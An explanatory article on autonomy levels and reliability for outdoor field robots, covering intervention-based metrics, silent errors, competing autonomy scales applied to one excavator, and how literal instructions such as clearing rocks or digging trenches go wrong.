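# Autonomy levels and reliability of robots in unstructured field environments

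## What are field robots, and what does reliability mean for them?

A field robot is a mobile machine that works outdoors or on a work site not designed for it. *System-Level Testing and Evaluation Plan for Field Robots* (Norris and Patterson, 2019) lists farm work, firefighting, construction, demolition, search and rescue, and jobs around explosives as uses. It adopts a definition from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute that also requires the robot to keep itself safe while doing tasks that do not repeat. Field robots differ in autonomy, which is their ability to work without a person at the controls. Some move only when a person moves a joystick, while others can work toward a goal for hours on their own.

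People often claim that field robots become less reliable as they become more autonomous. This claim can mean at least three different things, and a robot could support one of them while contradicting another. Distinguishing them requires defining some terms, starting with the places where these robots work.

### The forest and the factory

A welding arm in a car plant is very precise, but it depends heavily on its surroundings. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers design the robot and its surroundings together, and that the production line is "designed to admit no surprises". If something unexpected still happens, a supervisor steps in and restarts the line.

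In an unstructured environment, nobody knows the layout, ground or objects in advance, and any of them may change during the work. *BotanicGarden* (2023), a collection of sensor recordings for testing robot navigation, describes such places as lacking clear, regular features, which leaves navigation software little to recognise and track. Trees can also block the satellite signals a robot would use to find its position.

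*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 missions in Finland, Switzerland and the UK in which a team sent ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kilograms, to map trees. In Finland the robot sank up to its body in a bog, and the team concluded that neither laser scanners nor cameras could have detected such holes in advance. At Wytham Woods, near Oxford, they surveyed a plot in October but could not use it again in June because metre-high undergrowth had blocked access. The robot's built-in WiFi was too weak for the operator to follow the mission, so the team set up a small network of radio relays among the trees.

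Jud, Kerscher and colleagues (2021), in *HEAP*, describe building sites as also "notoriously unstructured and quickly changing". They fitted their robot excavator with laser scanners partly because cameras do worse in heavy dust. Energy is another limit. In remote places it often determines whether a mission is viable, according to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), and the onboard computers use some of it.

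Field robots also can't simply be reset when they fail. In tests of *Habilis-β* (2026), a control model for robots, a robot repeated one task for a fixed period, typically an hour. Whenever an attempt ran over the time limit, the developers reset the robot and the run continued. The Finnish mission, by contrast, ended in the bog. Thierauf and Scheutz point out in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* that a robot under water or in space usually cannot rely on an operator to help it recover.

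### From remote control to autonomy on one excavator

Jud and colleagues at ETH Zurich built HEAP, a 12-ton walking excavator with a wheel at the end of each of its four legs. It is a useful example because people have operated essentially the same machine in very different ways.

In teleoperation, a person at a distance controls the robot's movements directly and continuously. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) credits the engineer Thomas Sheridan with distinguishing this from supervisory control, in which the robot has some autonomy. Jud and colleagues built a second, identical excavator for remote driving, with five cameras and a video delay of only 100 milliseconds. Its operators dug a 200-metre cable trench through soil full of live Second World War ammunition, and cleared rocks from a steep creek below a rockfall. Someone watching a screen cannot feel whether all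 four wheels are on the ground, so an automatic controller balanced the legs while the operator worked the arm. Experienced operators considered this controller irreplaceable.

In supervisory control, the person controls the robot less directly. *Teleoperation, telerobotics and telepresence*, a survey of the field, treats the remote-controlled robot as a model for any complex machine in which one human oversees many separate automatic control loops. On HEAP, a person lays out the excavation in a user interface, and the software described in *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (2023) plans the earthworks, the digging and the driving.

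At the far end of the range, HEAP built a dry stone wall. It scanned 131 irregular stones and concrete blocks and stacked 109 of them into a wall 10 metres long and 4 metres high. The blocks weighed about a ton each, and the average placement error was under 13 centimetres. Each stone took roughly 12 minutes, or 22 if the machine had to turn it over first.

There was still a person in the cabin for safety, who did not touch the controls. This kind of supervision is typical. On the forest missions, a safety operator followed ANYmal with a remote control. So "autonomous" in a field report usually means that nobody was steering, and it is worth checking whether somebody was standing by. Formal scales divide the degrees of human involvement into numbered levels, which have their own problems.

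### Reliability, failure and intervention

Electropedia's entry *reliability* (2015) gives the standard engineering definition of reliability as the "probability of performing as required for the time interval", under given conditions. Engineers write it as R(t), the probability that a machine that works at the start is still performing as required at time t. A reliability figure is therefore meaningful only if it is clear what the machine must do, for how long, and under what conditions.

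A robot's reliability outdoors depends heavily on where it is working. On one Finnish plot, ANYmal walked 234 metres in about seven minutes without help. The next day, on boggy ground nearby, the same robot needed help seven times in under 14 minutes before the team abandoned the mission. The usual way to define these limits is an operating envelope, which states the ground, weather, speed and nearby people within which a machine may work autonomously. To find out what a robot can cope with, Norris and Patterson recommend starting on a clear path, then adding obstacles, harder behaviours and rougher terrain in turn until something fails.

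"Autonomy" needs pinning down too, because on some definitions the common claim can hardly be stated. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, propose a measure called fulfillment. Take all the courses of events that a robot's program could produce from any starting point, and work out what share of them reach the goal in time:

fulfillment = (size of the set of successful runs) / (size of the set of all possible runs)

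A robot that scores 1 never needs help. A thermostat, for example, scores 1 but does almost nothing. If autonomy means needing no help, more autonomy is nearly the same as more reliability. In the common claim, "autonomy" must instead mean how much of the task people have handed over to the machine.

Reliability figures also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, reviewed studies of search-and-rescue and military ground robots and put the mean time between failures at 6 to 20 hours, depending on the criteria for a failure. Thierauf and Scheutz examined 445 dives by Sentry, a deep-sea survey robot. Something departed from the plan on 192 dives (43%), but only 24 (about 5%) ended as failed missions. The researchers used two language models to classify the dive reports and settled the cases where the models disagreed.

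Field researchers often count interventions instead. An intervention is any action by a person to correct, help or rescue a robot during a task it should have done alone. Teams apply this definition differently. In *WildOS* (2026), a system for finding objects outdoors, the operator takes over when the robot has got no closer to its goal for more than 60 seconds while staying within a 10-metre radius. The operator then drives it about 5 metres in the right direction and hands control back. If the operator has to stop the robot to prevent a collision, the whole run counts as failed, whereas under the rules for *Habilis-β* an emergency stop counts as an ordinary intervention.

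The usual summary figures are the mean time between interventions (MTBI) and the mean distance between interventions (MDBI). If the robot worked alone for N stretches, lasting t₁ to t_N seconds and covering d₁ to d_N metres, then:

MTBI = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N) / N

MDBI = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

On the first forest mission of Mattamala and colleagues, the robot needed help twice in 576 seconds. Its three autonomous stretches averaged 176 seconds and 85 metres. They total about 529 seconds, so a person was driving for the other 47. The robot needed no help on the second mission, so its average autonomous stretch was the length of the whole mission, 432 seconds. A longer mission might have produced a higher average, or the robot might have needed help in the eighth minute.

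These averages depend on the operators as well as the robot. Mattamala and colleagues merged all commands within 10 seconds into one intervention, partly because their safety operators reacted differently. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot standing still, while experts gave the robot more time and stepped in when they saw inefficiency or failure.

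Some interventions do not follow a failure. *SAFARI* (2026), an inspection system, ran autonomously for 97.6% of its mission time. Its few interventions included precautionary ones when the robot was heading straight for an obstacle, and one to speed up the last stretch because of overheating and a low battery. Human drivers also intervene as a precaution when testing self-driving cars. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), they initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements that companies testing in California reported for 2022 and 2023, in some cases purely out of caution.

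### Breakdowns, stoppages and silent errors

Over-cautious operators raise the intervention count. A more serious problem lowers it, and understanding that problem requires distinguishing three kinds of fault.

A breakdown damages or disables part of the machine. On Sentry, this might be a flooded sensor or a motor that no longer responds to commands. In two of the studies that Carlson reviewed, crews could repair two-thirds of the failures in the field, so a breakdown does not always end the job.

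A stoppage halts the task even though the machine still works. *SAFARI* describes a case in which fast camera movements disrupted the robot's estimate of its own position. False obstacles then appeared on the map around its base, and the robot could not compute a path past them.

A silent error occurs when a robot finishes a task wrongly and no one notices. *Agibot* (2026), a planting robot for agricultural research, attempted 55 seed drops and got 52 right. It misplaced two seeds, and a mechanical fault left one target with no seed. The researchers were checking every drop, so these errors were not silent. On a working farm, the robot would keep going after misplacing a seed, and the farmer might find out weeks later from a gap in the row. A robot can also survey the wrong patch of seabed without malfunctioning if its instructions are wrong. Sentry's records include dives where people had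 entered survey points that were not the places of interest.

A robot's own records may not show that it failed. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, calls a run a "false success" if the robot logs it as a success but the outcome was wrong. Bedi simulated a two-armed robot, disturbed the objects so that the robot would sometimes miss, and tested whether software could identify the false successes afterwards. When the robot passed a cube from one arm to the other, the software caught 97% of the false successes from joint data alone. When the robot pushed a peg into a socket, the software caught only 65% from joint data and 94% from camera data. Bedi considers the joint figures optimistic because the simulator had no sensor noise.

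That was a simulation of indoor tasks, but the same thing happens with real hardware. In *DeepInsight II* (2026), one run on a physical robot failed even though both software modules involved returned "success". The robot's estimate of its position had drifted by about 10 to 20 centimetres, which used up at least half the margin for the handover between the modules.

An intervention count misses silent errors because it goes up only when a person notices a problem and acts on it. Suppose a robot makes 20 planting errors a day. Someone walking behind it notices and fixes 15, so the log shows 15 interventions. Someone who checks once an hour notices and fixes 4. The robot looks almost four times as reliable in the second log, even though 11 more errors remain in the field.

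Even people who are present do not always correct a robot's failures. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) gave people a button for correcting a service robot. Some did not use it when the robot failed, even though they were at an event and watching closely. The researchers expect people to catch fewer failures in ordinary use. Silent errors can be counted only by inspecting the finished work.

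### Three meanings of "reliability falls as autonomy rises"

In one version of the claim, illustrated by the planting example, reliability falls because fewer errors are caught. When a robot is under close control, a person constantly corrects it. Without that person, the robot makes the same mistakes, but more of them remain in the finished work, so the robot and human together become less reliable. Testing this version means comparing finished jobs under different amounts of supervision, because the number of logged interventions can fall while the work gets worse.

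In the exposure version, a more autonomous robot usually works for longer between visits, so there is more time for something to go wrong. Even with the same fault rate, a machine left out overnight is more likely to have trouble before its next check than one checked every ten minutes. How much more likely depends on how the faults are spread over time. The relevant evidence is a record of when failures happen during long runs.

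When a robot relies on a human supervisor to rescue it, the supervisor is the weak point. Someone who has had nothing to do for an hour may lose track of what the robot is doing, which human-factors researchers call being out of the loop. When the robot then needs help, that person is slow to take over or does the wrong thing. As the robot improves, its failures may therefore become rarer but harder to recover from. Researchers need experiments on supervisors to find out whether this happens, because robot logs alone are not enough.

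## How are levels of autonomy defined for field robots?

Testing whether reliability falls as autonomy rises requires a way to compare how autonomous robots are. Engineers usually use levels of autonomy, which are steps on a scale of how much of a task a machine does without a person. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Gyagenda and Roth, 2023) cites a review that covered twenty such scales. The scales measure different things, so a robot near the top of one can be near the bottom of another.

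### Who makes the decision?

The best-known early scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who drew it up in 1978 for remotely operated machines under the sea. It describes how a person and a computer share a decision. In the wording that later became standard, its ten levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
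3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
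10. The computer decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

Some of these steps matter much more than others in the field. A robot that loses its radio link at Level 5 waits until someone approves its plan, but at Level 6 it goes ahead when the veto time runs out, even if nobody saw the warning. Only the robot's reporting changes between Levels 7 and 9. A Level 9 robot might make no more mistakes than a Level 7 robot, but people might correct fewer of them because they hear less about what it did.

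The scale works well for a single decision, but most jobs involve more than that. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A weeding robot might photograph the crop and identify the weeds by itself, then wait for the farmer to choose which to spray. Its level of automation would be high for gathering and analysing information, and low for deciding.

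Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, later combined the stages and levels into one measure, the degree of automation. It rises when a machine does more of any stage or when automation reaches a later stage. A robot that chooses which plants to spray has a higher degree of automation than one that only points out the weeds.

Ranking two robots by autonomy is easy if one does at least as much as the other at every stage. It is harder if one only finds weeds and the other only sprays them, with a person doing the other stage in each case. By convention, later stages count for more, but there is no agreed figure for how much more.

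### ALFUS and the washing machine

A washing machine runs a whole cycle without help, but few people would call it highly autonomous. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) uses this example to explain why needing no help is not enough. NIST is the US government's standards institute, and the framework came out of 17 workshops with engineers from government, the military and industry. It rates a robot on three axes:

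- **Mission complexity** depends on how many subtasks the job has, how much the robot must plan as it goes, and how closely it must work with others.
- **Environmental complexity** depends on things like terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference.
- **Human independence** depends on how much of the mission time people spend interacting with the robot, how much of the plan they write beforehand, and how detailed their orders are.

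For environmental complexity, NIST proposes a ratio:

environmental complexity = (number of moves open to the robot) / (number of those moves that serve the task)

The ratio of possible moves to acceptable ones is 1 in the middle of a flat, empty field, where every move is acceptable. If a robot among trees can go in eight directions and only two lead through, the ratio is 4. If none do, it is infinite. The ratio does not capture some kinds of difficulty. For example, it can be 1 on a bridge barely wider than the robot, so the framework separately rates how tight the fit is.

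To score a robot, engineers break its mission down into small tasks and score each task on every metric. They then average the scores upwards, giving some metrics more weight than others. In one example, a vehicle moving to an observation position scores 6 on one metric and 8 on another, with weights of 1 and 1.2:

(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

This calculation divides by the number of metrics rather than the total weight, so with the same weights two perfect tens would come to 11. NIST leaves open whether the weights should add up to a fixed total, and for now allows only weights of 0 and 1. It also warns that an average can mislead. If a robot's perception is too poor to support its tactical skills, the lower of the two scores is the one to use.

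The scores on the three axes could also be added together, but the workshop participants generally thought that a single number would oversimplify. For example, scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence have the same total as 2, 5 and 8, which might describe a robot doing a simple job almost alone, and 7, 2 and 6, which might describe a robot doing a complicated job on easy ground.

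At the first workshop, in 2003, "level of autonomy" meant a robot's position on all three axes. By the December 2007 version, it meant human independence alone, and the three-axis combination had been renamed "contextual autonomous capability". Under the later definition, an ant and a fully autonomous robot might share the highest level of autonomy, although their missions and surroundings are completely different. A washing machine would also rate highly, which the three axes were meant to prevent.

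The newer meaning is still more useful for testing the claim about reliability. Under the old one, a robot could become "more autonomous" by moving from a lawn to a forest, and the forest might cause any extra failures. Under the newer one, independence from humans is measured separately, so researchers can keep the task and terrain constant and change only how much people do.

The framework gives these reference points for human independence:

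| Level | What the person does | Share of time spent interacting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controls the robot remotely | Not stated |
| 1–3 | Makes the decisions and sets waypoints | 66–95% |
| 4–6 | Approves decisions and sets tactical goals | 36–65% |
| 7–9 | Sets strategic goals and receives reports | 6–35% |
| 10 | Almost nothing | Approaching zero |

A robot's autonomy level depends heavily on what counts as interaction. On ANYmal's first forest mission, a person drove the robot for about 8% of the time, which would put it at Levels 7 to 9. But a safety operator followed it throughout, and NIST suggests that interaction time could include monitoring. If it does, the share is close to 100% and the robot falls to the bottom of the scale.

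### Scales for robots and heavy machinery

In 2014 Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers published a ten-point scale for robots that work with people, based on who does the sensing, planning and acting. At points 1 to 3 the person controls the robot, although at point 3 the robot may steer away from an obstacle on its own. At point 4 the person makes the plan and the robot carries it out. At point 5 both work on plans, but the person chooses.

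From point 6 up, the robot can do the whole task, and the points differ in how people are involved. At point 6, a person watches and steps in if the robot is struggling. At point 7, the robot asks for help itself. At point 8, the person only gives it a broad goal, such as a place to reach. At point 9, the robot does everything under continuous human monitoring, and at point 10 it needs no human involvement.

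The step from point 6 to point 7 is important outdoors because a robot at point 7 has to recognise when it is in trouble. Any fault it can't detect will go unreported unless someone is watching.

Makers of heavy machinery tend to start from cars. SAE, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, has a scale running from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that drives itself everywhere). Power & Motion's *The 5 Levels of Autonomy in Off-Highway Equipment* describes a version for construction, farm and mining machines, which Peter Bleday of the components maker Danfoss presented in 2023:

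- **Level 1:** The machine helps with one function, such as steering, and the operator controls the rest.
- **Level 2:** The machine steers, accelerates and brakes in some circumstances, while the operator directs and monitors it.
- **Level 3:** The machine makes some decisions, such as stopping for an obstacle. The operator is still on board and has the final say on safety.
- **Level 4:** One person on or near the site supervises several machines.
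- **Level 5:** The machine works without human input or oversight.

This scale differs from the one for cars at Level 4. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a person taking over, but it only has to work in limited conditions. Bleday's Level 4 machine can do its job 95–97% of the time, and otherwise stops and calls for an operator. Over a ten-hour shift, that means 18 to 30 minutes of help. The percentage doesn't show whether this is one long intervention or many short ones.

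Even Level 5 may involve people. Bleday's main example of Level 5 is driverless mine trucks, which staff in distant control centres monitor as needed. In 2023 Bleday put most of the industry between Levels 1 and 3, and expected most sectors to settle around Level 4, partly because contractors and farmers whose income depends on their machines want someone present.

The car scale also covers little of the work that field machines do besides driving. Trimble, which makes guidance systems for construction and farm machines, considers the scale a good fit when the aim is to get a vehicle from A to B. An excavator also has to dig once it reaches the site.

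### How long can the robot be left alone?

Girish Chowdhary, Chinmay Soman and Katherine Driggs-Campbell designed a scale specifically for field robots. All three worked at the University of Illinois or at EarthSense, a farm robotics company that Chowdhary and Soman co-founded. They wanted levels that did not depend on a robot's technical design, according to the farming publication No-Till Farmer. Their scale is based on how much attention a robot needs, measured mainly by the time between interventions.

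The short labels in this table come from Driggs-Campbell, Chowdhary and colleagues, in *Increasing the Level of Autonomy for Agricultural Robots*:

| Level | Time between interventions | What the person may stop doing | Where the person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing: the person drives throughout | At the controls |
| 1 | 5 minutes | Steering ("hands off") | Within sight of the robot |
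| 2 | 1 hour | Following and watching it constantly ("eyes off") | On site or nearby |
| 3 | 8 hours | Concentrating on a single robot ("mind off") | Usually on site, overseeing many robots |
| 4 | 3 days | Monitoring from the site ("monitoring off") | Off site |
| 5 | More than 3 days | Programming every improvement ("development off") | Not specified |

At Level 1, the robot reacts in simple ways, such as staying in the middle of a crop row or spraying when it detects a weed. A person has to follow it through the field. The most familiar example is the GPS-guided tractor, which drives along a programmed path while someone sits in the cab in case of surprises.

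A Level 2 robot can follow a route, avoid most obstacles, and only occasionally gets stuck. The person no longer has to walk behind it and can do other jobs nearby, but must stay in the field and probably can't oversee more than one or two robots. The label "eyes off" is slightly misleading, since the person still has to monitor the robot in case it needs rescuing.

The researchers expect large deployments to become attractive at Level 3, because one person can look after a whole team of robots. That person may still have to swap batteries, make repairs or free a stranded machine. The definition is not quite consistent, because the robots are supposed to cope with unusual situations for several days, but the time limit is eight hours.

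At Level 4, people no longer need to be in the field. The robots find their base station, get a fresh battery, make minor repairs and get themselves out of difficulty, sometimes with remote help. Much of this depends on equipment around the robot. A farmer could move a robot closer to Level 4 by building a battery-changing station and improving the radio link, without improving the robot's driving.

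Robots at Level 5 also learn, improving beyond their original programming and sharing what they learn with robots on other sites. *Levels of Autonomy for Robots*, which describes the scale more fully, gives the example of rain. At Level 3, a person rearranges the work when rain is coming. At Level 4, the robots check the forecast and decide when to go out. At Level 5, they learn to finish the affected jobs the day before.

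Learning is separate from time between interventions, though. A simple robot that cannot learn might run for a week without intervention on an easy site, and it is unclear whether that robot would count as Level 4 or Level 5.

Up to Level 4, each level requires 8 to 12 times as long between interventions as the one before. The failure rate this implies depends on how failures are spread over time. On its first forest mission, ANYmal averaged 176 seconds between interventions, which falls short of Level 1, although the share of time an operator spent driving it would put it at 7 to 9 out of 10 on ALFUS.

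Both results make sense because the help was frequent but brief. Mattamala and colleagues found that most interventions across their missions needed less than 20 seconds or 5 metres of manual driving. The safety operator tended to step in repeatedly during some parts of a mission and leave the robot alone for the rest. Someone overseeing such a robot could not do another job, even though they would rarely be driving.

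Like the fulfillment measure, this scale is a poor fit for testing the claim about reliability, because a robot's level rises as it needs less help. The scale also doesn't count errors that no one notices, so a planting robot could move up a level because its owner stopped checking the rows.

### One excavator on every scale

Suppose an excavator is digging a cable trench and its supervisor is in an office 80 kilometres away. The supervisor draws the trench on a map, the software proposes a digging plan, and the machine starts once the supervisor approves it. It digs alone for an hour at a time, until it encounters something it can't handle. It then stops and alerts the supervisor, who drives it remotely for three minutes. During each hour of digging, the supervisor also spends two minutes approving the next part of the plan.

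The excavator works alone for 60 minutes out of every 63, or 95% of the time. The supervisor is busy with it for five of those 63 minutes, or 8%.

| Scale | What the level is based on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, for the plan | The software proposes and the supervisor approves | 5 out of 10 |
| Sheridan and Verplank, for each scoop | The machine acts and the cameras show the result | 7 out of 10 |
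| Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens | A level for each stage | High for gathering, analysing and acting; medium for deciding |
| ALFUS human independence, by time | The supervisor interacts 8% of the time | 7–9 out of 10 |
| ALFUS human independence, by role | The supervisor approves decisions | 4–6 out of 10 |
| Beer, Fisk and Rogers | The machine asks for help when stuck | 7 out of 10 |
| Off-highway machinery | The machine works alone 95% of the time | Level 4 |
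| Field robots, by time | It works alone for an hour | Level 2 |
| Field robots, by location | The supervisor is off site | Level 4 |

The off-highway and field-robot scales both run from 0 to 5, but the same number can mean different things on each. If the field-robot level is based on time, the machine here is at Level 4 on the off-highway scale and Level 2 on the field-robot scale.

They would also react differently to changes in the excavator's performance. If each rescue took ten minutes instead of three, the excavator would work alone only 86% of the time and miss the off-highway Level 4 figure, but its field-robot level would not change because its time between interventions would still be an hour. If it got stuck twice as often and each rescue took half as long, its share of time working alone would stay the same, but its time between interventions would halve.

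### Are levels useful?

Disagreements like these have led some people to give up on levels. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* notes that published levels rarely agree, and that a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, rejected the concept. Gyagenda and Roth describe a test of ten frameworks on six unmanned aircraft. Only four could classify all six, and only one did so unambiguously. Even that one could not distinguish an aircraft that flew unsupervised from one that needed supervision or one flown remotely.

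Autonomy levels are hard to apply partly because machines have several functions, each automated to a different extent. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe how several airlines introduced strict automation levels for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other systems separately, in combinations that don't follow a simple order. Engineers automating oil drilling had a similar experience. When a speaker at a 2014 industry workshop asked whether anyone found levels useful, nobody said yes.

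Giving each function its own level would fix this, as the four-stage model already does for the stages of a task. Bleday, quoted in Power & Motion, makes a similar argument for heavy machinery, where engineers automate a vehicle's tasks one by one. A soil compactor has only a few tasks, which are planning its route, making a set number of passes and managing the compaction. Jamieson and Skraaning object that with enough separate levels, every machine gets its own description and general predictions are no longer possible. This is a real drawback for anyone hoping to compare all machines on one scale, but it matters less to a contractor choosing between two compactors.

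A machine's level also depends on where it works, as ANYmal's trouble in the Finnish bog showed. *Coordinated Science Laboratory 70th Anniversary Symposium* (2022) places agriculture and transport at Levels 1 to 4, because full autonomy is possible in some of their environments some of the time. It describes full autonomy across agriculture as unlikely because farm environments are so uncertain.

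Autonomy levels are easy to manipulate. Gyagenda and Roth point out that a company testing self-driving cars can reduce its disengagement rate by choosing easy routes, times and weather. A robot maker could similarly increase the time between interventions by testing on a flat, dry field. The obvious remedy is to state the operating envelope along with the level. A buyer can check a claim that a robot is Level 3 only if it includes conditions such as "on dry grassland below a 10-degree slope".

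Researchers disagree more sharply about whether levels can predict how well people and machines will perform together. Jamieson and Skraaning examined a 2014 review by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments on the degree of automation. Only four had used participants who weren't students, and to these Jamieson and Skraaning added their own study of nuclear plant operators. Routine performance improved with more automation in one of the five studies, worsened in another, and showed no relationship in the other three. They conclude that levels may predict performance on simple laboratory tasks, but that there is little evidence they do so in complex work.

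The five studies are a small sample, and none put a person in charge of a machine on rough ground. They give good reason not to assume that laboratory results carry over to field robots, but they can't show that the results don't. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* identifies a related gap in existing models, which do not quantify how changing a machine's autonomy level would affect its performance on a particular mission.

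David Kaber, a professor who works in human factors engineering, has defended levels against this kind of criticism. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber accepts that the experimental results are inconsistent but considers levels handy and the best thing researchers can currently offer designers. He would refine them, and he points to SAE's adoption of a scale for cars as a sign of their value. Jamieson and Skraaning are unconvinced, noting that the SAE scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, and that researchers have had about 65 years to show that levels are useful.

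A more modest defence of levels is that they help people communicate. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes six levels for explaining spacecraft capabilities to lawmakers, officials and the public, while describing autonomy as a continuous scale. Poor predictions matter little for this use, as long as nobody treats a level as a measure of safety.

Gyagenda and Roth take a different approach and build performance into the measure of autonomy. Their framework covers which capabilities a robot has, how precisely it performs them and how quickly it responds. For precision, they compare the spread of errors that the task allows with the robot's actual spread:

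score = (allowed variance) / (actual variance)

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so if a trench allows a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in depth and the excavator achieves 5, its score is the allowed variance divided by the achieved variance, or 100/25 = 4. The score is zero if the robot's errors exceed the limit, as they would with a standard deviation of 12 centimetres.

Gyagenda and Roth call this score "reliability", although it measures precision, not the probability of working correctly for a given time. The score would help someone buying an excavator, but it would not help test whether reliability falls as autonomy rises, because a less precise machine would automatically count as less autonomous. A fair test has to rank robots by how much of the task people have handed over, and separately count their failures on the same job and the same ground.

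## Why do tasks such as clearing rocks fail when a robot follows the instruction literally?

People can count a robot's failures only if they agree on what the job was, and outdoors they often don't. Literal execution means doing exactly what an instruction says while missing conditions the speaker took for granted. A robot may do this without any malfunction, finishing the job and logging a success while leaving the field in worse condition than before.

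The risk grows as people hand over more of a task. Someone driving an excavator by remote control can leave certain rocks alone without explaining which ones. If the same machine gets a one-line order, its software has to determine which rocks to leave. Mistakes in that choice also repeat. A worn gripper might drop one rock in twenty, but a robot with the wrong rule for choosing rocks will repeat its mistake whenever it meets the same kind of rock.

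### "Clear the rocks from this field"

Suppose a farmer gives this order to a robot with a camera, a digging bucket and a trailer, then leaves for the day.

"Rocks" has no lower size limit, so a strictly literal robot would try to pick up all the gravel and take far too long. A minimum size of 10 centimetres would fix that, but the robot would then drive past a half-buried boulder if only 8 centimetres of it showed. Some rocks also belong where they are, such as boundary markers and stones holding down a tarpaulin, and the robot might remove those too.

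Knowing what the clearing is for would settle many of these cases. If the farmer wants to plough, a robot that clears only the surface leaves behind stones at plough depth that can break the plough. If the farmer wants to mow hay, only stones high enough to hit the blades matter, and digging out the rest ruins the grass unnecessarily. On the Moon, even loose soil can be a hazard, because a lander's exhaust throws up large amounts of it at high speed (Dreyer, Petruska and colleagues, 2026, *Lunar Site Preparation Technology Development from ASPECT*).

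The instruction also doesn't specify where the rocks should go, only that they must leave the field. If the nearest place outside the field is a drainage ditch, a robot that minimises its driving would fill it with rocks. On the way, the robot might flatten a row of seedlings because nobody told it to protect them. It might also collect the eggs of a ground-nesting bird, which can look a lot like pebbles.

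A robot that follows the instruction literally also leaves the holes unfilled. A round boulder 70 centimetres across takes up about 180 litres, so digging out a fully buried one leaves a hole big enough to trap a tractor wheel.

It is also unclear when the job ends. A robot that stops when its camera shows no more rocks may miss some because the grass is long or the light is fading, but a robot that must be certain no rocks remain will never stop.

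Finally, the robot needs a rule for when to ask the farmer. If the bucket catches on something that won't move, a robot that follows the instruction literally pulls harder, even though the object might be bedrock or the concrete cover of a well. But if the robot calls about every doubtful stone, the farmer gains little by leaving it to work alone.

A neighbour hired for the day would ask two or three questions and know the rest from working on farms. The farmer could write all of this down for the robot, but would probably forget something.

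### "Dig the trench to this line"

Orders on building sites sound more precise but have similar gaps. An order to dig a trench "to this line" could mean that the trench stops at the line, that one edge follows it, or that the trench is centred on it. With a bucket 60 centimetres wide, confusing the edge with the centre puts the trench 30 centimetres out of place. The order also gives no depth, so a shallow groove would satisfy it. A robot that follows the order literally might pile the soil right at the edge of the trench, where the soil's weight could push the wall in on whoever lays the cable.

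A robot told to dig along a line will dig through any buried pipe that crosses it. *ExT* (2025) describes excavator control software with a routine for hidden obstacles such as rocks and pipes. When the bucket hits something immovable, the software has to detect the stall from the arm's own sensors, open the bucket and pull back to a safe position. This is sensible for a rock, but hitting a gas pipe may already cause an accident, so the machine needs a map of the pipes before it starts.

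### Replacing the words with measurements

Engineers usually replace vague orders with a measurable end state. The farmer's order might become: "Leave no stone wider than 10 centimetres in the top 25 centimetres of soil. Stack the stones in the north-east corner. Fill each hole to within 5 centimetres of the surrounding ground, and stay 2 metres away from fences and flagged objects." The robot can then choose its own route, and anyone with a spade and a tape measure can check the result.

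NASA's project page *Christopher Dreyer*, named after a Colorado School of Mines researcher, explains that craters and impact debris cover the lunar surface, and that crews must clear them before building a landing pad. In 2021 NASA asked for proposals for a lightweight autonomous system that could level a site, compact the soil and remove the rocks. *CraterGrader* (Lee, Younes and colleagues, 2023) took two limits from that request, which were that the site must be within 1° of level and its surface smooth to within 1 centimetre.

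To check both, a surveyor measures the height z of the ground at n points and fits a flat plane through them:

z = ax + by + c

slope = arctan √(a² + b²)

smoothness = √[(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) / n]

Here r₁ to rₙ are the heights of the points above or below the plane. Smoothness is therefore the root mean square (RMS) of these heights, a kind of average bump size. A 1° slope rises about 17 centimetres over 10 metres.

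Engineers can put compaction into numbers too, using relative density. This compares the soil's void ratio e, which is the volume of the gaps divided by the volume of the grains, with the loosest and densest packing possible for that soil:

relative density = (e_loosest − e) / (e_loosest − e_densest)

If the void ratio is 1.0 at its loosest and 0.5 at its densest, a requirement of 90% means getting it down to 0.55.

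Lee and colleagues built a robot of under 25 kilograms with a blade beneath its body and a chain-mail mat dragging behind. In an indoor sandbox, they dug a crater 1 metre wide in a site 5 metres square, gave the robot the site's boundaries and left it to work for about 30 minutes. It first drove around to map the ground. It then calculated which high patches to push into which low ones so as to minimise this sum over all the moves:

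total effort = sum of (volume moved × distance moved)

A flat target therefore determines where the material goes and what happens to the holes, two things the farmer's order left open. The soil around the crater's rim goes into the crater. If there isn't enough, the calculation also shows which hollows to leave partly filled.

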